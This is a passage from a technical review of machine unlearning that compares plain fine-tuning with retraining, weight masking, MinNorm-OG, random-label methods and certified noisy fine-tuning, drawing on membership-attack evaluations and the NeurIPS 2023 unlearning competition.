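The assumptions about features affect only the retrained model's loss. Fine-tuning returns the original weights w_o whatever the features are, because w_o already satisfies the constraint in the fine-tuning problem and no weights are closer to w_o than w_o itself. Using more of the remaining data doesn't help. In a simulation with 30 remaining and 10 forgotten examples, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on between 1 and 29 of the remaining examples, and the loss on the forget set stayed at zero.

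### Masking the weights first

One remedy is to remove what the original weights retain of the forget set before fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues propose masking the weights for features that occur only in the forget set, which means setting them to zero. In the two-weight model, setting v to zero gives the retrained model exactly. Theorem 3 shows that when the forget set and the remaining data share no features, the masked model has the same losses as the retrained one.

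The developer has to decide whether to keep the weights for shared features. Keeping them leaves the loss on the remaining data at zero. If they are discarded, fine-tuning has to learn them again, and it may not fully succeed when it uses only part of the remaining data. Under the theorem, keeping them is therefore the better choice.

But the forget set may also have influenced the shared weights. Suppose the remaining example is (1, 1, 0) with target 2 and the forgotten one is (0, 1, 1) with target 3. The original weights are (1/3, 5/3, 4/3). Masking the third weight leaves (1/3, 5/3, 0), which fits the remaining example exactly, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Retraining on the remaining example gives (1, 1, 0). For the forgotten example, the original model predicts 3, the masked model 1.67 and the retrained model 1. Ding and colleagues consider this kind of difference negligible under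 their assumptions, but here the masked model's squared error on the forgotten example is less than half the retrained model's.

A deep network has no separate weight for each feature, so the practical version selects weights by their gradients. The developer freezes the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the remaining data, then trains the other half with correct labels for the remaining data and random labels for the forget set. This is no longer fine-tuning on the remaining data alone, and the experiments don't separate the effect of freezing weights from that of the random labels.

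When the forget set was an entire class, the results were close to retraining on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When it was a random sample, the results were much closer to retraining on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the masked network misclassified 3.2 percent of the removed images, compared with 5.8 percent for a retrained network. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on new images was 69.2 percent, compared with 74.6 percent after retraining. A membership attack on CIFAR-100 labelled 69 percent of the removed images as unseen, compared with 50 percent after retraining, so the removed images still stood out, but because they were labelled unseen too often rather than too rarely.

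### Fitting the remaining data is too weak a target

The fine-tuned weights (1, 2) minimise the loss on the remaining data, but gradient descent from zero on that data alone could not have produced them. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) explain why in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*. Training on A from zero can only move the weights along (1, 0), so a model with v = 2 must have been trained on other data. Its weights show that the missing example had a nonzero second feature.

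Their Theorem 2.1 extends the zero-gradient argument to any update from the original weights that combines descent on the remaining data, ascent on the forget set and random noise. If the model fits every example exactly, both gradients are zero, so neither descent nor ascent changes the weights and the update only adds noise. In practice the fit is never quite exact, and ascent can amplify the small remaining errors, but this doesn't move the model towards the retrained one.

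Block and colleagues therefore also require the unlearned model to be the simplest of all the models that minimise the loss on the remaining data, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the two-weight model, this requirement selects (1, 0).

This target is well defined but differs from exact unlearning. If training starts from small random weights, retraining on A leaves v at its random starting value. Setting v to exactly zero would hide B, but the resulting model would still differ slightly from a typical retrained model.

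To reach the target, Block and colleagues alternate between two steps in an algorithm called MinNorm-OG. The first shrinks the weights, but only in directions that do not change the outputs on a sample of the remaining data, at least to a first approximation. It finds the change Δ that minimises

‖w + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²,

with Δ at right angles to the gradients of those outputs. The second step is ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data, which repairs any damage.

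In the two-weight model, the method may change only v, and its first step takes v from 2 to 2 − 2/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this step halves v, which took weight decay 139,000 steps. With λ = 0, it sets v to zero. Block and colleagues prove that the method is exact for linear models. For a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, they prove only that a version of it fits the remaining data with no more active neurons than remaining examples, and the resulting network may differ from a retrained one.

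They also tested plain fine-tuning on small networks. In one experiment, the remaining data followed a sine curve, and the forget set was poisoned points with a target of 1.5. The table shows the median, over 20 trials, of the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve.

| Epochs | Plain fine-tuning | With a penalty on large weights | MinNorm-OG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.89 |
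| 100 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.84 |

Plain fine-tuning did change the network here, but a thousand epochs still left a gap larger than the height of the sine curve. Gradient ascent on the poisoned points left a far larger gap of 1,700 after the same number of epochs.

In another test, the network had learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1 by shape. In the remaining data, colour alone distinguished them, and a retrained network would use colour because it is easier to learn. Fine-tuning does little to make a network switch to colour when it already classifies every remaining digit by shape. After ten epochs with access to a tenth of the remaining data, the predictions of fine-tuned networks matched the colour on 73 percent of the test images, while those of MinNorm-OG matched it on all of them.

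### Does the linear argument apply to deep networks?

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also uses overparameterised linear regression, because the theory of deep networks is still at an early stage, and suggests that the insights may transfer. Its main theorem is that two models that learned the same datasets in different orders diverge exponentially under the same gradient ascent rule, so at most one of them can match the retrained model.

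Fine-tuning does change deep networks somewhat. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 misclassified about 8 percent of a removed class, whereas the theorems for linear regression predict no errors. One reason for the difference is that image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the gradient on the remaining data never quite disappears.

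Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on this kind of loss keeps increasing the weights, and their direction converges to the separator with the widest margin. Fine-tuning and retraining on the remaining data therefore approach the same direction regardless of where they start, which seems to favour fine-tuning.

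However, the convergence is extremely slow. With a fixed step size, its rate is 1/log(t) after t steps, according to Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018). They improve it to log(t)/√t by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that a large constant step size still gives a rate of 1/log(t).

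The same direction also doesn't guarantee the same predictions. Suppose A is now (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and both are in the positive class. Their scores are u and v. Training on both from zero increases u and v equally. At a learning rate of 0.01, both reach 5 after about 30,000 steps, which makes the model 99.3 percent confident on each example.

If the developer then fine-tunes on A, u keeps growing while v stays at 5. After another 2.2 million steps, u reaches 10, which is still only twice v. The direction of (u, v) turns towards (1, 0), as the theorem requires, but the model stays 99.3 percent confident about B however long fine-tuning continues. A model retrained on A from zero would have v = 0 and be 50 percent confident about B.

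A result from continual learning is the closest counterpart to the projection formula. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) studies training on a sequence of tasks with a weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Apart from a scaling factor, each new task moves the weights to the nearest point that separates its data with a sufficient margin. If the original model already separated the remaining data with that margin, its weights would not move. Plain fine-tuning has no such penalty, but it stops after a few epochs, which also keeps the weights near their starting values.

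Fine-tuning may forget more in a deep network than in these linear models. In a linear model, the gradients on the remaining data always span the same directions, so fine-tuning can never move the weights along v. In a deep network, those directions change as the weights change, and training on the remaining images can alter weights that also affect the model's outputs on the forgotten ones.

Fine-tuning can remove the data's influence only if it moves the weights. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) points out that ordinary training with random batches stays fixed at any point where every example has zero loss, because the noise from the batches vanishes along with the gradient. In an experiment that resembles failed unlearning, the researchers made a network memorise random labels and then trained it on the correct ones until its training loss was zero. Its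 accuracy on new images was only 48 percent, so training on the correct labels had not undone the effects of the random ones. They then continued training with a fifth of the labels randomly flipped at each step, and accuracy rose to within one percentage point of a normally trained network's.

Noise can therefore erase some effects of a network's earlier training, but it does not necessarily lead to the retrained model. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes how, in noisy training with a small learning rate, the weights drift slowly along the set that minimises the loss. With noisy labels, they drift towards flatter regions, where the loss curves less. The influence of the starting weights would disappear only if fine-tuning and retraining drifted to the same final weights.

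A large learning rate can push the weights out of the minimum where the original training left them. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature, so the weights move away if ηh is greater than 2. At a rate of 0.01 this requires a curvature above 200, but at 0.1 a curvature above 20 is enough. If the original training ended with a very small rate, as it does on a cosine schedule, the network may have settled in a minimum too sharp for a rate of 0.1. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) fine-tunes on CIFAR-100 with a schedule that peaks at 0.1.

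*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) bases a theory of unlearning on this kind of instability. It treats forgetting as successful when the updates escape the original minimum. The analysis combines descent on the remaining data with ascent on the forget set. Without the ascent, the update reduces to the formula above, and the distance stays constant in a flat direction, where h = 0. Escaping the minimum also doesn't determine where the weights end up, so it is a weaker standard than matching a retrained model.

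The linear argument explains why brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate removes so little, but it does not prove that a deep network keeps everything. The 2026 paper *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* gives a practical example of the predicted pattern, in which a fine-tuned ResNet-18 kept its performance on the remaining data and lost little of what it had learned from the forget set.

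### Random labels and the forget set's neighbours

If the remaining data provides no useful gradient, a developer can create one by giving the examples to be forgotten random labels and training on them together with the remaining data. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse this combination for logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples. They keep the weights finite by using target probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They add weight decay and let it tend to zero only after training has converged, so the result doesn't depend on the starting weights.

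Proposition 3.3 shows that this restores agreement with the retrained model on every remaining example. It does not restore agreement on other inputs that resemble the forgotten examples. With two equally likely labels, the model learns to give each forgotten example a score of zero, or 50 percent confidence, whatever score retraining would have given it. Part of the difference between these two scores carries over to any input that is partly a combination of forgotten examples.

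The original two-weight model, with its outputs treated as classifier scores, shows the effect on an input halfway between A and B.

| Procedure | Final weights | Score for A | Score for (1, 0.5) | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels for B, correct target for A | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retraining on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models agree on A, so testing on the remaining data could not distinguish them. Plain fine-tuning leaves the score for the halfway input too high, and random labels push it too low.

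Dolgova and Stich looked for such errors in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, after removing half of the training images of couches. A retrained network classified 49.6 percent of new couch pictures correctly. Plain fine-tuning scored 58.6 percent, although that gap was not much larger than the variation between runs. Gradient ascent scored only 31.0 percent, so it had damaged the network's ability to recognise couches in general.

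The paper's own method replaces the random labels with better estimates of a retrained network's predictions. It trains a small network on the remaining images most similar to the forget set and uses that network's predictions as labels for the forgotten images. The resulting model classified 53.4 percent of the removed couches correctly, compared with 47.4 percent after retraining and 79.0 percent after plain fine-tuning. This accuracy fell to 20.0 percent when the small network was trained on randomly chosen remaining images, so the method depends on choosing similar images. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 159 for plain fine-tuning and 1,559 for retraining.

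## How far from retraining does fine-tuning end up when it is measured?

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar and colleagues compared fine-tuned and retrained networks by their errors on the forget set. They used two small image classifiers, All-CNN and a slimmed-down ResNet-18, and averaged results over three runs. Before unlearning, both networks classified every image in the forget set correctly. The table shows how many they got wrong afterwards.

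| Forget set | All-CNN, fine-tuned | All-CNN, retrained | ResNet, fine-tuned | ResNet, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces of one celebrity | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| All faces of one celebrity | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 10.0% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |

By this measure, ten epochs of fine-tuning had no effect in six of the eight cases. In the best case, the network still recognised 90 percent of the images it should have forgotten, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of that class.

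The fine-tuned networks also kept recognising new pictures of a removed class. The test set still contains that class, and a retrained network cannot predict a class it was never trained on. Retraining All-CNN without one celebrity therefore raised its test error from 10.2 to 18.4 percent. After fine-tuning, the error was 10.0 percent, so the network almost certainly still recognised the celebrity.

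### What the error rate should be

Ding and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a ResNet-18 over five runs. Fine-tuning took about 2.5 minutes and retraining took 82.

| Forget set | Model | Error on forget set | Forget set that attack labels unseen | Accuracy on remaining data | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | Fine-tuned | 8.36% | 40.76% | 99.92% | 94.41% |
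| | Retrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.81% |
| Random CIFAR-10 sample | Fine-tuned | 0.18% | 1.70% | 99.92% | 94.25% |
| | Retrained | 5.80% | 13.91% | 100% | 94.30% |
| Random CIFAR-100 sample | Fine-tuned | 0.11% | 5.66% | 99.97% | 75.45% |
| | Retrained | 24.75% | 49.68% | 99.98% | 74.57% |

(The paper's opening table has two column headings the wrong way round. It appears to show that fine-tuning cut accuracy on the remaining data to 40.76 percent, but that figure belongs to the membership attack, as the fuller table later in the paper confirms.)

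When the removed images are a random sample, the retrained network's error on them is almost the same as its error on new images, as expected for a network that never trained on them. The two errors are 5.8 and 5.7 percent on CIFAR-10, and 24.8 and 25.4 percent on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned network still performs about as well on the removed images as on the remaining training data, with errors of 0.18 and 0.08 percent on CIFAR-10.

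When only part of a class is forgotten, the target error rate on the forgotten examples should be the error rate on new pictures of the same kind, not 100 percent. The two rates are equal only if no remaining example has that label.

CIFAR-10 is a lenient test. A retrained network classifies about 94 percent of the removed images correctly, so a network that forgot nothing would miss that target by only about six points. On CIFAR-100, where new images are harder to classify, it would miss by 25 points.

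Averaging can make the gap look even smaller. Ding and colleagues average the differences from retraining over the four measures in the table, and for the random CIFAR-10 sample, fine-tuning's average difference is 4.48 points. Two of those measures are accuracy on the remaining data and on new images, and a model can match retraining on both without forgetting anything. The average difference over the other two measures, which concern the forget set, is 8.9 points.

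Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right target for error on the forget set depends on why the data is being removed. For privacy, the error should match that of a retrained model. If the forget set contains biased or harmful labels, however, the developer may want the model never to repeat them, so the error should be as high as possible. Plain fine-tuning misses both targets because its error is lower than the retrained model's.

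They also describe how to estimate the privacy target without retraining. The developer sets aside validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set and measures the unlearned model's error on them. The model never trained on these images, so any correct answers must come from generalisation. Their unlearning method raises the error on the forget set, saves a copy of the weights after every epoch, and then returns to the copy whose forget-set error is closest to the validation error. Returning to an earlier copy would seldom help with plain fine-tuning, which rarely raises the forget-set error above the validation error.

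### Mislabelled examples

If the forget set contains only mislabelled examples, the developer can check whether the model still makes the mistakes it learned from them. Kurmanji and colleagues also included plain fine-tuning in their label-swapping experiment. They swapped the labels of 100 images, which were half of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes and a fifth of the training set. The table shows how often each network confused the two classes on 200 correctly labelled test images.

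| Network | Original | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92 | 79 | 18 |
| All-CNN | 81 | 67 | 11 |

Fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of the extra confusion in either network. The wrong labels had changed how the networks told the two classes apart, and training on the correctly labelled half did little to reverse this. This failure is different from remembering individual images, because none of the networks had seen the test images. The fine-tuned networks made no errors on the remaining data, so a developer who checked only that data would have missed the confusion.

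Fine-tuning did better on a language task in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify sentences as toxic or normal, but they deliberately labelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal in the training data. They then used those mislabelled sentences as the forget set. The original model classified 78 percent of new toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and fine-tuning on the remaining data reduced this to 48 percent.

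The effect may be larger here because the original model had not fully fitted its training data. It classified only about 92 percent of the sentences about other subjects correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to more than 99 percent. The model could therefore still learn from the remaining data, whereas in an image classifier with no training errors the gradient is close to zero from the start. Even so, the fine-tuned model still let through almost half of the toxic sentences about one group, so it was far from repaired as a moderation system.

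### When similar examples remain

The study also removed small groups from broader categories. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 sorted the CIFAR-100 images into 20 categories, and the forget set was every picture of an aquarium fish. Four other kinds of fish remained in the "fish" category. The researchers ran similar experiments with vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, on dogs within a category of mammals and on a subgroup of women's faces.

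The aim was to reduce accuracy on the forget set as far as possible, so the main results do not include a retrained model. Without one, it is hard to know what accuracy retraining would have given, because a network that never saw a dog might still classify many dogs as mammals. But a retrained model would have seen neither the removed pictures nor the test pictures of the same group, so its accuracy should be about the same on both. If the unlearned network's accuracy differs greatly between them, this suggests that it still retains information about the individual removed pictures.

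| Forget set | Accuracy on removed examples, before → after fine-tuning | Accuracy on new examples of the same group, before → after | Difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish | 100.0% → 76.7% | 90.0% → 62.3% | 10.0 → 14.3 points |
| Dogs | 99.5% → 90.7% | 89.4% → 88.3% | 10.2 → 2.4 points |
| A subgroup of women's faces | 98.9% → 69.2% | 81.4% → 67.6% | 17.5 → 1.7 points |
| Mislabelled toxic sentences | 85.1% → 50.0% | 78.1% → 47.7% | 7.0 → 2.3 points |

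The network had become worse at recognising aquarium fish in general. The difference grew for these fish, so the fall in accuracy from 100 to 77 percent is not evidence that the network had forgotten the individual pictures.

In the other three experiments the difference almost disappeared. This is the most favourable evidence for plain fine-tuning in any of these comparisons, though it is only an average over three runs. In the face experiment, fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the other categories' training images from 99.5 to 91.6 percent, so the network had changed a good deal. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning can make a network forget only if it changes the weights.

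Fine-tuning also caused little loss of accuracy on the examples most like the forget set. Accuracy on new pictures of the other four kinds of fish fell from 80 percent to 77.8 percent. A method called DELETE reduced accuracy on the removed aquarium fish to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on new pictures of the other fish to 2.8 percent.

### Traces that error rates miss

Relearn time was the first test to show that matching errors are not enough. Golatkar and colleagues measured it by training each network on the complete dataset again and noting the first epoch in which its loss on the forget set fell below a fixed threshold. In their charts, fine-tuned networks relearned the forget set quickly, and sooner than retrained ones.

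This test adds little information beyond the error rates for plain fine-tuning, because a network that still classifies the whole forget set correctly has hardly anything to relearn. It is more informative about gradient ascent. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 class, gradient ascent gave All-CNN an error of 100 percent on that class and 20.2 percent on the test set, compared with 100 and 21.1 percent for the retrained network. Judged by these errors, the network had forgotten the class almost perfectly. Yet it relearned the class very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in its weights.

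A crude unlearning method can reveal which images were forgotten. When Golatkar and colleagues trained a network on random labels for the forget set, its predictions for those images became almost pure guesses. A retrained network's predictions are also less confident for those images than for its training data, but not to that extent. An attacker could therefore identify the forgotten images by looking for unusually uncertain predictions.

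The membership attack in *Forgetting Outside the Box* measures this kind of uncertainty by the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the network spreads its prediction over many classes. Golatkar and colleagues trained a classifier to use this entropy to tell remaining images from test images. After fine-tuning, the classifier still labelled too many of the 25 forgotten images as training data. Fine-tuning also did poorly on relearn time and their other measures.

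The attack that Ding and colleagues used led to the same conclusion. For the random CIFAR-10 sample, it identified 98 percent of the removed images as training data after fine-tuning, compared with 86 percent after retraining. For the whole class, it identified 59 percent after fine-tuning and none after retraining.

Kurmanji and colleagues trained their attacker directly to distinguish forgotten images from test images, using the network's loss on each. They then tested it on other images, half of them from the forget set. An attacker that learns nothing from the loss would be right 50 percent of the time.

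| Network and forget set (CIFAR-10) | Original | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, whole class | 71.1% | 75.6% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-18, 100 images | 65.3% | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| All-CNN, whole class | 66.5% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| All-CNN, 100 images | 71.4% | 75.0% | 48.7% |

In three of the four cases, the attacker did slightly better after fine-tuning than before. Fine-tuning had provided no protection.

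### One rule for all images, or one for each

All of these attacks apply the same rule to every image, such as "if the loss is below this value, the network trained on the image". Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call them population attacks and show in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that they make unlearning methods look more private than they are. A stronger attacker uses a separate rule for each image.

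A made-up case with two photographs, one easy to classify and one hard, shows the difference. A retrained model is 98 percent confident about the easy one and 20 percent about the hard one. After some unlearning procedure, the original model is 99.5 percent confident about the easy one and 60 percent about the hard one.

Suppose the attacker uses a single threshold of 80 percent. The easy photograph always scores above it and the hard one always below, whichever model the attacker is looking at, so the attacker learns nothing and guesses right half the time. With separate thresholds of 99 percent for the easy photograph and 40 percent for the hard one, the attacker guesses right every time. The unlearned model is the same in both cases, but it would get a perfect privacy score on the first test.

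To draw each line, the attacker needs to know how confident both kinds of model tend to be about that particular photograph. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted an existing attack called LiRA for this. The attacker trains many models, some that learn the photograph and then unlearn it and others that never see it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's confidence and checks which curve better matches the model under attack. This takes far more computing than a population attack, which is one reason most unlearning papers use the weaker kind.

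Hayes and colleagues tried per-image attacks on several unlearning methods, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and ran corresponding tests on the Google language model PaLM 2. The stronger attacks showed that the methods provided much less protection than earlier tests had suggested, and in some cases none. The results also varied widely within the forget set, where unlearning made some examples harder to detect and others easier.

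Hayes and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the model forgetting some examples faster than others. Fine-tuning stops after the same number of epochs for the whole forget set, so at any stopping point the model will have forgotten some examples too little and others perhaps too much. They tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it did not improve privacy.

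Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. For two of the leading methods, the one by Kurmanji and colleagues and the sparse fine-tuning by Jia and colleagues, more than half of the remaining training examples became easier to detect after unlearning. The sparse fine-tuning had come within half a percentage point of retraining on a population attack.

Weak attacks already give good evidence that plain fine-tuning leaves traces of the data it was meant to remove, and stronger attacks mostly confirm this. The choice of attack matters most for improved versions of fine-tuning. These often withstand weak attacks, which could mean that the data is gone or that the attacks are too crude to detect it.

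### The NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used a separate rule for each image to test plain fine-tuning. Their paper, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, reports on an unlearning competition that ran from September to November 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and attracted 1,121 teams.

The task was to remove some people's data from a ResNet-18 that estimates age from photographs of faces. The forget set contained every training photograph of those people, about 2 percent of the training data. The organisers' baseline was plain fine-tuning for one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Entrants could use at most about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

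To score a method, Triantafillou and colleagues estimate the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning separately for each image in the forget set:

1. They train many original models with different random seeds and apply the unlearning method to each. They also train equally many models without the forget set.
2. For one forgotten image, they record how confident each model is in the correct label.
3. They try many cut-off rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Some rules use one threshold and others use two, because an unlearned model's confidence may have the right average but vary too little from run to run.
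4. They keep the rule that works best and convert its error rates into an estimate of ε.

If a is the share of one group of models that the rule misclassifies and b is the share of the other, the estimate is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a).

When δ is negligible, ε is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 if the best rule is wrong 40 percent of the time for both groups, and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 if it is wrong 10 percent of the time for both. An image's points halve with each step of 0.5 up in ε, so an image with an ε of 2.2 gets a sixteenth as many points as one with an ε of 0.4. The average over all the images is the method's forgetting score. The final score is also reduced if the model is less accurate than a retrained one on the remaining data or on new images.

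Apart from sampling error, an ε estimated from attacks is only a lower bound on the true value. A better attack might reveal a larger value, so the estimate is not a guarantee. The attacks also use only the model's outputs, so they could miss information that is visible in the weights.

Triantafillou and colleagues later compared seven of the top entries with plain fine-tuning and other established methods, using 1,024 models of each kind. Plain fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score. It classified 93.6 percent of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6 percent for the retrained models.

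An eight-point difference does not sound disastrous. The original model classified about 99 percent of all its training images correctly. If it did equally well on the forget set, a single epoch of fine-tuning had already covered some 40 percent of the distance to the retrained model's accuracy. But accuracy on the forget set turned out to be a poor guide to the forgetting score, and several methods with similar accuracy differed greatly in how easily an attacker could detect the removed images. (The paper describes fine-tuning's accuracy gap as the "lowest", but this must be a slip, since it also says that fine-tuning performed poorly on this measure, where smaller is better.)

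Accuracy is the share of the forget set for which the model ranks the right label first. A model that is 60 percent confident in the right label therefore scores the same as one that is 99.9 percent confident. A model can also recognise too many of the hard photographs and too few of the easy ones and still have the right average.

Fine-tuning did much better as one step in a longer procedure. Most of the leading entries deliberately damaged the network and then repaired it, usually by training on the remaining data. One entry reset the weights that a gradient test linked to the forget set, and others reset whole layers or added random noise to them. Another first trained the network to give uniform predictions for the forgotten faces. It then alternated between training the network to separate its outputs for forgotten and remaining faces and training it normally on the remaining data. Several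 of these entries scored higher than the established methods.

This helps explain why plain fine-tuning usually changes a network little. Training on the remaining data restores accuracy well, both on that data and on new images, but an undamaged network has almost nothing to restore. Once something else has disturbed the weights, the same training can recover what the network can learn from the remaining data without recovering everything it learned from the forget set.

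The evaluation takes far too much computing for a developer who wants to check a single deletion. Its most rigorous form, with 20 independent repetitions, requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. A lighter version reuses models between repetitions and still needs 8,192 of each. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more computing than retraining.

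They suggest that a developer could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests. That would work only if the method performed consistently on new data. When they tried the competition entries on a dataset of handwritten characters, with little or no further tuning, only some still beat the established methods.

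## Can added noise give fine-tuning a guarantee for neural networks?

Noisy fine-tuning damages the network and then repairs it, like several of the best entries in the NeurIPS competition. Here the damage is random noise of a calculated size, which makes a proof possible. Koloskova and colleagues believe theirs is the first certified method to cover arbitrary non-convex losses, including those of neural networks. The guarantee holds for a network of any size, but in practice the required noise has ruined networks with millions of weights unless the guarantee was very weak.

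### Earlier certificates for smooth losses

Earlier certificates for non-convex models require a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the weights do. This excludes networks with ReLU, a very common activation function, because its slope jumps at zero. Most of these methods also use L to set the amount of noise, and L is hard to calculate for a modern network.

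*Langevin Unlearning* adds noise from the start of training. The developer uses noisy gradient descent and moves the weights back into a bounded region whenever they leave it. After a deletion request, the developer continues the same process on the remaining data. The noise in training already gives every example some protection, and the extra steps strengthen it for the deleted ones. The stronger the initial protection, the fewer extra steps are needed.

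The proof relies on noisy descent settling into a distribution of weights that doesn't depend on the starting weights. Koloskova and colleagues point out that this distribution must also meet a condition, roughly that no narrow bottleneck separates two large regions of likely weights. In their view, this condition mostly limits the method to smooth convex problems such as logistic regression.

The method in *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) instead returns to a checkpoint from earlier in training and runs gradient descent on the remaining data from there. At that checkpoint, models trained with and without the forget set have had less time to diverge.

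The drift is hard to limit because a gradient step on a smooth non-convex loss can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + ηL, where η is the learning rate. If ηL is 0.1, a hundred steps could increase the distance almost 14,000-fold. The noise has to be large enough for the worst case, and Koloskova and colleagues object that it therefore grows exponentially with L. They also list noisy training among the method's assumptions, whereas *Rewind-to-Delete* describes its method as black-box and applicable to models trained without unlearning in mind.

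### The noisy fine-tuning algorithm

The main version of the method by Koloskova and colleagues has five steps:

1. Treat the original weights as one long vector. If its length exceeds a limit C₀, scale it down to C₀.
2. Compute the gradient g on a small batch of remaining data. If it is longer than C₁, scale it down to C₁.
3. Update the weights: w → w − γ(g + λw) + ξ, where γ is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight.
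4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy updates.
5. Fine-tune on the remaining data in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise.

Without the clipping and the noise, this would be plain fine-tuning. The original training can use any optimiser, and the last step can be as long as the developer likes. The last step never uses the forget set, so, like a readout function, it can't create a difference that the noisy weights did not already contain.

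The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same five steps. The developer doesn't have to produce the retrained model, because it is used only in the proof.

### Why the shape of the loss does not matter

Imagine running the algorithm twice with the same batches, once from the original model and once from the retrained one. After the first clip, both weight vectors have length at most C₀, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. If the two models are a distance z apart before an update, then before the noise is added they are at most

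(1 − γλ)z + 2γC₁

apart after it. The two gradients may point in opposite directions, however irregular the loss is, but neither can move its model by more than γC₁. Clipping therefore replaces the smoothness assumption. A gradient step can add a fixed amount to the distance but can no longer multiply it.

The distance may still grow, since nothing forces the two models towards the same minimum. The noise instead makes their distributions harder to tell apart. The proof uses a lemma from research on differential privacy, which says that hiding part of the distance, a, in one step costs at most a²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence. Once the steps have hidden the whole distance between them, the sum of these costs limits the total divergence. (The actual proof uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and is easier to convert into ε and δ.)

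The divergence grows with the square of a, so hiding the distance in small pieces makes the total smaller. Suppose the two models are 10 apart and σ is 10. Hiding the whole distance in one step gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, whereas hiding a distance of 1 in each of ten steps gives a total of 0.05 nats.

Ten doses of noise with a standard deviation of 10 add up to one dose with a standard deviation of about 32, which would also have given 0.05 nats. Spreading the noise out helps because the gradient steps in between can repair some of the damage.

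### How much noise the theorem requires

Theorem 4.1 states how much noise is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning. Without weight decay, it is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)².

C₀ accounts for the distance at the start, and C₁γT for the distance that the gradient steps might add. Extra steps reduce the required noise until T reaches C₀/(γC₁). Beyond that point, they increase it because of the distance they might add.

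With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, a learning rate of 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best number of steps is 200, and each step must add noise with a standard deviation of about 29 to every weight. In a network with 20,000 weights, a weight vector of length 20 has a typical weight of 0.14, so the noise is about 200 times larger. A clipped gradient can move the whole vector by at most 0.1 per step, which is too little to undo the damage.

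The simplest alternative is output perturbation, which clips the original weights and adds all the noise at once. With the same limits, it needs noise with a standard deviation of 194. Each of the 200 fine-tuning steps adds much less noise than that, but the combined standard deviation is 407 because the guarantee must also hold when gradient steps push the models apart. A learning rate of 0.0001 with 20,000 steps would reduce the standard deviation at each step to 2.9, but the combined value would still be 407.

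Weight decay can reduce the noise. If γλ is between ½ and 1, the requirement is

σ² = 72γλ ln(1/δ) / ε² · (C₀(1 − γλ)ᵀ + C₁/λ)².

The influence of the starting weights now shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and earlier noise decays too instead of accumulating. But decay this strong also erases what the original model learned from the remaining data.

### Clipping the weights at every step

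The second version of the method, model clipping, leaves the gradient alone and clips the updated weights to a length C₂ before adding noise:

w → clip(w − γ(g + λw)) + ξ.

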